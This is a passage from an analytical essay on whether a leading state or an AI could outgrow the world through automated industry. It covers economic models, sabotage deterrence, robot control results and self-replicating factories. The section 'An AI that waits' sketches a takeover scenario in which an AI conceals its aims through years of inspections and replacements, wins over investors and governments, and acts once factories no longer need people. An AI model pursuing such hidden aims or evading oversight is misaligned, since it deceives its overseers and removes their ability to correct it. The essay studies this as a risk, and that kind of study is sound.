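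Existing machines such as lathes are widely sold and well documented, which makes them predictable but also easy to copy. If an AI used only tested designs, its owner would have few technical secrets to protect except the AI itself, which a thief could copy as a file. A molecular machine would be much harder to build, but rivals who learned of it would still not know how to make one.

The leader's own companies would probably help the technology spread. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own citizens richer, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese ones. Davidson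 therefore expects a lot of diffusion by default, though he wonders whether American companies could keep most of the profits, buy the foreign factories, or tell their AIs not to help foreigners copy anything.

The last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc if they foresee that some of its members could later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a single country could use its government to stop regions from breaking away.

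He tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the United States and its allies, which already restrict exports of AI chips to China, are most likely to make such an effort. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AIs to control the economy could also do it. He suggests that a leader could then make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy, though that would take machines nobody has built.

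### A simulation of two rival blocs

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by the economist Sytsma (2026), models the contest between copying and accumulation. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that keeps widening by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He notes that this does not mean the leader can force anyone to obey, so it falls short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

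The model follows a leader and a follower. Write x for the gap in the quality of their AI and z for the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. When computer hardware is plentiful and any initial advantages have ended, the gaps change according to

dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here a is the rate at which copying closes the quality gap, and b is the rate at which the follower catches up in use. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improving the AI widens its use. If a and b are both positive, the lead widens when βρ is greater than ab.

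In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both 0.2, so copying alone would halve the quality gap in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and the lead grows anyway because βρ (0.81) is greater than ab (0.04). In another example, a and b are both 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead disappears because βρ (0.005) is well below ab (0.0625).

A lead can also grow in two other ways. If better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, a becomes negative and the quality gap reinforces itself. And if hardware is scarce, a richer leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres that the follower cannot afford. The second route is close to the existing-technology reply, because it depends on accumulating equipment rather than on AI that improves itself.

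Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions, giving the leader an initial advantage of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and following both blocs for 20 years. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs were on course to converge. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the other bloc in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the initial advantage and how fast investment responded. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. A longer initial advantage made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs were converging.

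These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma had no evidence for several inputs and so drew them at random from wide ranges. More than three-fifths of the range for the quality gap rests on the assumption that AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it. Self-improvement was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

An estimated 2,500 of the runs included self-improving AI, and 1,942 of those reached a hundredfold gap, usually after around ten years. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only 82 did, nearly all of them through investment in hardware. So in this model, a leader that relies on wealth and equipment alone seldom gets that far ahead of its rival, though a much smaller gap might be enough to win a war.

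Self-improving AI may not require new physical machines, since developers can test software in a data centre without building a factory. A leader might keep its ordinary robots and improve only the AI that runs them. That would fit fairly well with the reply that existing technology is enough, although physical processes, such as concrete setting, would still take time even with better software.

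Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One package of measures restricted the leader's access to advanced computing and slowed its construction of new hardware. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI but only 12 percent of cases with it. Limiting the leader's foreign sales did much less. Acting earlier usually worked better than acting more forcefully later. The model leaves out alliances and war, and it assumes the AI does what its owners want.

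### Stopping a leader by sabotage

A follower that cannot catch up might attack the leader's industry. Suppose that industry doubles every year. Destroying a quarter of it would set the leader back about five months, and destroying half would set it back a year. To cancel a two-year head start, the follower would have to destroy three-quarters of it, which would mean a full-scale war. A smaller attack could cause more delay if it hit something the rest of the economy needs, such as the few plants that make precision gears or the data centres that run the robots.

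In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence around the data centres. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into world domination, and that states would threaten to disable any project that seemed about to do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the possible steps, from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying its data centres or chip supply. If each side knows the other can take these steps, neither has much reason to race.

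Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is realistic. The biggest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. They add that most AI companies have poor security, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

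Mines and power stations are at least as exposed, but it is harder to say when building them becomes a threat. Wildeford and Delaney criticize the original proposal on similar grounds, arguing that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could object to one particular activity, a large fleet of AIs designing their own successors without people. Industrial growth involves no similarly distinct activity. Governments do not regard a new steel mill as an act of war, and a country could double its industry several times by adding mills one by one.

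In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is a poor way to measure AI progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and satellites can't detect it. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or it might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Spying to measure a rival's progress would look much like spying to steal its technology.

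Observers would have fewer such doubts about the size of an industrial build-up, since no algorithm could produce steel without visible mills and power stations. Its purpose would be harder to judge, and the leader might not yet have decided whether to use the steel for tractors or tanks.

It is also doubtful that a leader would believe a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. An attack might also fail, or the victim might rebuild. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI project because of a threat loses about what it would lose in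 the attack, so it may as well carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence could be useful without stopping every project. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. They compare the policy to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which did not depend on Iran being afraid. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is less convincing as a defence of deterrence, because deterrence has failed if the threat has to be carried out repeatedly.

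Protecting AI projects could also make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the projects became very hard to sabotage secretly or through computer networks, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack. Two other RAND publications suggest alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that a conflict would do less damage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war.

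Rivals' decisions depend partly on how quickly technology spreads. A rival that expects to copy the leader's methods within a year or two can wait. If the leader succeeds in blocking copies, its rivals have a reason to attack, and they will want to do so early, when the leader is only slightly ahead and the evidence against it is weakest. Davidson thinks a leader needs to make this effort, but his analysis leaves out the attack it could provoke. Nuclear weapons might restrain both sides, but they would also make a mistake much worse.

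### Why others might let it happen

People who think a build-up would succeed often answer that nobody would want to stop it. Binder expects capital to flood into robot factories because they would be extremely profitable. Factory jobs for people might even increase for a few years, as investors competed for workers to build the first plants. Some people would object, since the same competition would raise the prices of physical goods. But a government that welcomed the boom could expect to be much richer within a few years.

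Binder also thinks restraint would be unstable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the whole country banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation would never go away, and Binder thinks someone would give in to it.

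Competitive pressure is a strong reason to expect that someone will build automated factories once they are possible, but a weak reason to expect one country to stay ahead. If no country can risk holding back, the followers will also buy robots, copy them and subsidise their own industries. The ratio of the leader's industrial capacity to theirs will then settle at a level set by its head start. A government that wants to dominate the world would therefore be little better off with a boom that every country joins than with a ban on automated factories.

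Competition could still help a leader in the early years by making its growth look normal. The leader could say it was only trying to keep up, which would often be true.

### An AI that waits

An AI acting for itself would have little chance of openly outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson considers a company that has a monopoly on advanced AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, and has nine months before it loses the monopoly. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to catch up in time. At one doubling a year, it would need nearly nine years, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. Davidson first thought the company was unlikely to succeed, though he later added that an AI that had already improved its own software might grow faster.

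A leader might try to start in secret. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that robotic factories able to copy themselves would be almost as dangerous as nanotechnology. The post cites an estimate that the number of factories could double in about five weeks, and suggests that an AI could build the first ones before anyone noticed. At that rate, one factory would become about a thousand in a year. But the estimate is for a compact factory that can make all its own parts, and nobody has built one. A participant in the discussion guesses that an ordinary machine shop would need around five years to copy its own equipment. The shop would still have to buy its electronics and perhaps its bearings, so a growing chain of such shops would leave a long record of orders.

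Another participant describes a more plausible course, similar to that of the patient AIs Karnofsky imagined. An AI that needed a complete robotic supply chain would win over investors and governments by explaining how much they could gain from robotic factories. People would learn what it really wanted only when the factories could run without them.

Most of the obstacles that a state faces would work differently for an AI that runs factories in Germany, China and the United States. The spread of technology narrows a state's lead, but it would give this AI more machines. The AI would not need half of world output to come from one country, and it could leave trade alone. Governments that threatened to sabotage each other would not be aiming at the AI, and if one bombed another's data centres, the AI might still be running the attacker's industry.

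These advantages depend on the same AI, or several that cooperate, being in charge in all those places. Rival governments would have good reasons to use different AIs and to check each other's systems for hidden loyalties. Where AIs with different aims ran different countries' factories, diffusion would also strengthen the AI's competitors.

Waiting would also require the AI to behave well through years of inspections, accidents and ordinary use. Developers would probably replace it several times before the factories could run without people, so its successors would have to share its aims and hide them as well as it did. The participant who describes the friendly AI thinks people might get "two or three shots" at correcting an AI that was only slightly superhuman and had no better tools than robot factories. But they would have to recognise those chances while the AI was advising their leaders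 and making many of them rich.

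## Where new designs would still be needed

An AI that waits until factories can run without people depends on technology that does not exist yet. Binder acknowledges that the automated economy whose growth he calculates would need new machinery, though he thinks it would be fairly straightforward to build once AI could do the thinking. If he is wrong, the reply that existing technology is enough implicitly depends on new inventions.

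### What an economy without people would need

The table grades the main parts of a self-sustaining automated economy.

| Part | What works now | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms, wheeled robots and drones | Factories make them in large numbers | In production |
| Humanoid robots | Several are on sale, but makers have not finished durable, dexterous hands | In production, except for the hands |
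| Dexterous control | AI can do many short jobs on a table, slowly | New design, in software |
| Unattended factories | Some production cells run for hours without people | Rearranged |
| Mines | Driverless trucks carry ore at some large mines, while people do the repairs | Rearranged |
| Chip plants | Machines carry the silicon from step to step, while technicians keep everything working | Rearranged, if AIs can learn what the technicians know |

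Unattended factories, mines and chip plants would combine existing technology in new ways, but they all depend on dexterous control, which would need a new design. A plan for world domination might need other new designs, such as better sensors for finding submarines.

Robot bodies are probably less of an obstacle than they seem. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and give no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such crude equipment, a capable AI should be able to do it too.

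Recent tests support him. In July 2026, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI control programs on 18 tasks with real robot arms, including plugging in a charger and capping a pen. The best program succeeded in 12.8 percent of its attempts. Human experts controlling the same arms remotely succeeded every time, though each had over 1,500 hours of practice. On these tasks, the failures clearly came from the programs rather than the arms. But short tasks on a table can't show whether the arms would survive a year in a mine.

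### What robots could do in late 2026

Control has improved quickly since then. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system built at Apple that lets a general-purpose AI model control a robot arm directly. Without training on the tasks, the model uses images from the robot's cameras, writes code to move the arm, checks the result and changes its plan if necessary. With Claude Opus 5.5 in control, a real arm succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts at twelve tasks, while two leading programs trained specially for robots managed 49 and 30.

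The model also improvised. When a mustard bottle was 4 centimetres out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards the arm. In another trial, it had to put an upturned bowl on a plate but could not grip the bowl, so it slid the plate against the bin the bowl was lying on and pushed the bowl off the edge.

Better general models were also better at controlling robots. On a set of simulated tasks, the same system succeeded 35.2 percent of the time with the older Opus 4.5 and 82.8 percent with Opus 5.5. This fits Binder's view that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

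The main weakness was speed. A successful attempt took 280 seconds on average, and the model spent 211 of those thinking. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that this makes the method impractical for now. If the thinking took no time, the average would fall to 69 seconds, close to the 44 and 62 seconds the specialised programs took when they succeeded. Faster computers would therefore help a great deal, at least until the arm's movements became the limit.

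Robots do worse in unfamiliar places. The robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56 percent of household trials, which included folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes they had not seen before (Salvador 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test of four control programs, one program's success rate fell from 53.9 to 34.3 percent when the testers changed the conditions. Programs often completed the early steps of a long task but failed at a final step that needed precision.

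Factories are easier for robots than homes because the same tasks repeat. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Another robot, made by the sewing-technology company Aitu, separates pieces of fabric with a 97 percent success rate, but that figure is for one type of fabric and one kind of product. Aitu's general manager says that humanoids can do individual steps well but can't run a whole production process without people.

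The same robot is slow. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report from June, Aitu's chief executive put the robot's efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a human worker's and said it needs different hands for different steps. The reporter had also visited a car factory to see its humanoids at work, but they had all gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. The carmaker BYD nevertheless planned to put more than 20,000 humanoids into its factories during 2026. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that worldwide shipments of humanoids quadrupled that year, but most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms in October.

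### Why control software is easier to test than chemistry

A strict version of the reply, which allowed no new designs, would fail here because nobody yet has software that can do every manual job. But the modelable-regime argument is about machines that must be built before anyone knows whether they work, whereas control software runs on robot arms that factories already make. If a grasp fails, the robot drops a cube and can try again a minute later.

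Bagherieh and colleagues tested how much such practice helps. They gave Opus 5.5 the 42 simulated tasks from *RoboDojo* and up to 48 practice attempts at each, and told it only whether each attempt had succeeded. After every few attempts, it reviewed the results and wrote notes and code for the next ones. In one task, it had to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row without being told that the tile must be the right way up. It worked out the rule by comparing the last pictures from a failed attempt and a successful one.

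Practice raised its average success rate from 26.4 to 84.1 percent on arrangements it had not seen before. The result is slightly inflated because the researchers repeated the practice five times for each task and tested the best version. Still, the best control program in July had managed only 8.8 percent on the simulated tasks, and human experts using virtual-reality controls had managed 76 percent.

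What one AI learns can also help others. Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, reached 19.8 percent after its own practice and 42.7 percent when it used Opus's notes and code.

Ten thousand robots that each attempted one task a minute would make 14.4 million attempts in a day. Mechanical designers can't learn nearly as fast. Programmers can rebuild software in seconds, but a new mechanical prototype takes one to two months in many industries, according to *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*.

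A robot can also correct many of its mistakes as it works. When the arm in Apple's tests missed its target, the model compared the gripper's position with the intended one, attributed the miss to the camera's alignment and compensated for it from then on. A chemist who misjudges an energy barrier, by contrast, may get the wrong product and have to start again.

This answers the modelable-regime argument well for most manual work, because the argument assumes that experiments are slow. It is less convincing where the process itself is slow or dangerous. Making a batch of advanced chips can take 14 to 24 weeks, so a robot technician that changed a setting might wait months to see the full effect, though measurements along the way would give earlier clues. A robot could not safely learn to run a blast furnace by making many serious mistakes.

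### Factories that make only one product

Even with excellent control software, an AI could not take over an automated factory through the internet and make whatever it wanted. Most automated factories make one product or a narrow range. To make something else, people have to change the tools and the fixtures that hold the parts, and sometimes the whole layout. People also load the materials, carry unfinished goods from one line to another and test the results. 3D printers can make different parts without retooling, but they handle only certain shapes and materials, and someone usually has to clean the printed parts and bolt them together.

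People could not easily prepare a factory for an AI in advance, either. Engineers normally design a product first and then the equipment to make it, so they would have to know what the AI was going to build. Automated equipment also can rarely make more of itself. Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* notes that almost all robotic workcells, the groups of machines that do one stage of production, are more complex than the things they make.

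All this makes it very unlikely that an AI could seize the world's factories and start producing new weapons the same week. These obstacles matter less if the AI has general-purpose robots that can change the tools as people do now, or if it only wants more of what a factory already makes. For example, a plant that makes gears for robot arms could keep making the same gears while its owner built more arms.

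Factories would still need a lot of retooling. The fast-growing economy Binder describes makes far more machinery than today's, and armies at war keep changing their weapons as the enemy adapts. Every change would require new tools, and often a wait for parts from another factory.

### How familiar parts surprise their builders

Tesla's difficulties with its humanoid robot Optimus show how hard it can be to go from a working machine to mass production. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the company has installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year. In October 2026 Elon Musk said reaching that rate would take at least another year because parts of the design were still changing. He now expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

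The hands are the main problem with Tesla's Optimus robot. The fingers must be soft enough to pick up delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant use, and they can't heal as skin does. Tesla's engineers also have doubts about the reliability of some custom gears, and Musk wants to be sure the robot won't wear out after a month. The AI is unfinished too. Tesla has no large fleet of robots collecting data, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* also reports that output had risen about tenfold in recent months, but the automated equipment on the production lines was causing trouble.

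Tesla is an experienced manufacturer, and motors, gears and soft coverings are all familiar components. But nobody could look up how long they would last when packed together into a hand. Tesla could not have learned this from simulation either, since the only sure way to find out whether a hand survives a month of work is to use it for a month.

A superintelligence might avoid some of this by settling for simpler hands. The arm in Apple's tests had an ordinary two-finger gripper that opened 8.5 centimetres wide.

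Even well-established machines can be hard to run without people. In the discussion of Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), an essay about automated workshops, one participant describes a company that spent more than ten years trying to automate its metal cutting. Its robotic cells could run unattended for six hours or more, but operators had to replace worn cutting edges once or twice a shift and then spend up to an hour getting the dimensions right again. On some jobs they had to clear away tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Two robots broke down because badly routed wires had bent too often. The driverless carts the company bought to carry parts between cells sat unused for more than a decade.

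Faults that are rare in one robot become common across a large fleet. Xinhua reports that one robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. A robot that failed on average once in 760 tasks would have about a one in twenty chance of a run like that. A hundred such robots, each doing the same amount of work, would fail about 300 times in eight hours.

Most of these faults did limited damage and did not compound. At the metal-cutting company, a speck of dirt could cause a false measurement, which made the cell adjust itself wrongly and spoil the next part or two before an operator corrected it. Factories can keep most errors small through inspections and spare stock. Despite their faults, the cells were more productive than manual work, and the company made a lot of money.

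An AI could therefore be fairly confident that unattended factories would eventually work, but much less confident about when. This uncertainty would be acceptable if the AI could wait, but a plan that depended on finishing before rivals reacted might fail if a few defective gears delayed it.

### Factories that copy themselves

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that something like Drexler's machines is probably possible, but offers two alternatives in case it isn't. Living cells already build large and complicated things, so an AI might design creatures that could build power stations and chip plants from plans stored in their DNA. If that also seems too fanciful, factories full of robots could make more such factories. This would be slower, but it would still give an AI an industry that could replace the human one.

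The conclusion is reasonable about independence from people, but the robot factories would lack much of what makes nanotechnology so alarming in Yudkowsky's scenario. His nanomachines double every hour and are too small to see, whereas the factories would take at least weeks to double and would need sites, power and deliveries.

The five-week figure comes from Feynman, an engineer who has wanted to build a self-reproducing machine since he was 17. He imagines a 50-kilogram metal shed, about a metre across, containing a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools, all about one-fifth of normal size. An AI in a data centre controls it. People supply steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the shed builds a copy of itself in about a month.

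His estimate starts with a human machinist, who he thinks would need about a year to make all the machines in a machine shop. Tools at one-fifth of the size have only one-fifth as far to move, so they should finish five times sooner. A robot that never sleeps can work four times as many hours, but Feynman assumes it is clumsy and takes twice as long over everything. This gives

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year

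or about five weeks. At that rate, one shed would become a billion in three years.

Freitas and Merkle also expected copying time to shrink in proportion to a machine's size, and their *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests that large replicators would be comparatively slow. Without the miniature tools, Feynman's estimate rises to 25 weeks. A full-size machine shop run by robots would rearrange existing technology. Most of the speed advantage comes from the miniature version, which would be a new design that nobody has tested.

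The participant who guessed that a machine shop would need around five years to copy its own equipment also objects more broadly that real machine shops spend little of their time copying themselves, even though skilled machinists can already make most of the parts. Shops buy tools from the rest of the economy, which can make tools much faster than a single shop could. If the guess means five years of one machinist's time, Feynman's adjustments for size, hours and clumsiness would reduce it to six months. This is much slower than five weeks, but still within Binder's central range for an automated economy.

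The parts that a shop cannot make are a bigger difficulty. The materials for Feynman's shed are, by weight, 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including all the electronics. Each copy would therefore need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram from outside. One critic points out that the steel is the easy part, and that the other parts would be better measured by their value, or by the number of people needed to make them, than by their weight. In the last doubling, from half a billion sheds to a billion, the world's factories would have to supply half a billion packs in five weeks. The sheds could double only as fast as the industries that made their chips and motor controls.

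The participant who had worked with the metal-cutting cells estimates that even a system for making almost any metal part would take excellent engineers 100 to 1,000 years of work. A large population of AIs could do that much thinking in days, but they would also have to build prototypes, and ten rounds at one to two months each would take 10 to 20 months. Making the electronics, plastics, lubricants and furnace linings would take further work. Feynman expects a large project lasting many years, and says it is only a hope that the sheds would need less and less human help as they multiplied.

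Another critic doubts that a superintelligence would want such a simple machine. People like small self-copying designs because they are easier to plan, but an AI could manage a very complicated economy and would gain from its specialised tools. It might expand existing industry and ship in whatever a new site needed. In that case, Binder's growth rates for whole economies are a better guide than the five-week figure.

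### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

Binder has studied one new design closely in the fourth part of his series. He asked how quickly a solar power system could produce enough energy to build a copy, if engineers designed it for fast copying instead of a long life. Existing solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because they have to survive for decades. He designed everything in his system to last one year.

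His panel is a plastic film that robots roll out and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Its two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, are each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for aluminium power lines on steel towers. Iron-air batteries supply power at night, storing energy by turning iron ore into metal and releasing it by letting the metal rust.

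A square metre of this film would take about 4 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it would produce an average of 40 watts, or about 3.5 megajoules a day, so it would generate the energy used to make it in little more than a day. The whole system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it.

The factories that make these parts also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have not made much yet, so each unit of output has to carry more of that cost. If λ is the growth rate per day, Binder's estimates give

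λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1

The 10.4 covers the energy that goes directly into the system, and 154λ covers the factories. Solving for λ gives a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, so the system doubles every 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise this to 16 days, and slow transport could raise it to about a month. With factories as heavy as today's, the system would double in 32 days instead of 13, before counting delays.

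This is new technology, but Binder left generous margins in several places. He assumes the panels convert 25 percent of sunlight into electricity, while the laboratory record for this kind of cell is 28 percent. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than a year. If it failed, replacing it with a simpler one would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55 to 50 percent.

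Fast growth also makes durability less important. If the system doubled every 16 days, panels more than six months old would make up less than a thousandth of the total. It would therefore hardly matter whether panels lasted six months or a year, although the plan would fail if they lasted only two weeks.

The time needed to build the factories is less certain. Binder used Claude to help design the system and to estimate the weight and construction time of its factories. He estimates that most would take two to three weeks to build, compared with one to two years for ordinary factories today. Nobody makes these solar cells on a large scale, and nobody has built the complete system or left a field of the film outdoors for a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would also run short at around five times the world's present power use, though engineers could probably do without the caesium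 and extract iodine from seawater.

The result also covers only the limit set by energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could hold growth back more, though he finds them harder to analyse. He allowed for decades of engineering advances when he chose his design, but he does not estimate how quickly a superintelligence could make them. Epoch AI would like more studies of this kind that vary the number and speed of the AIs doing the work.
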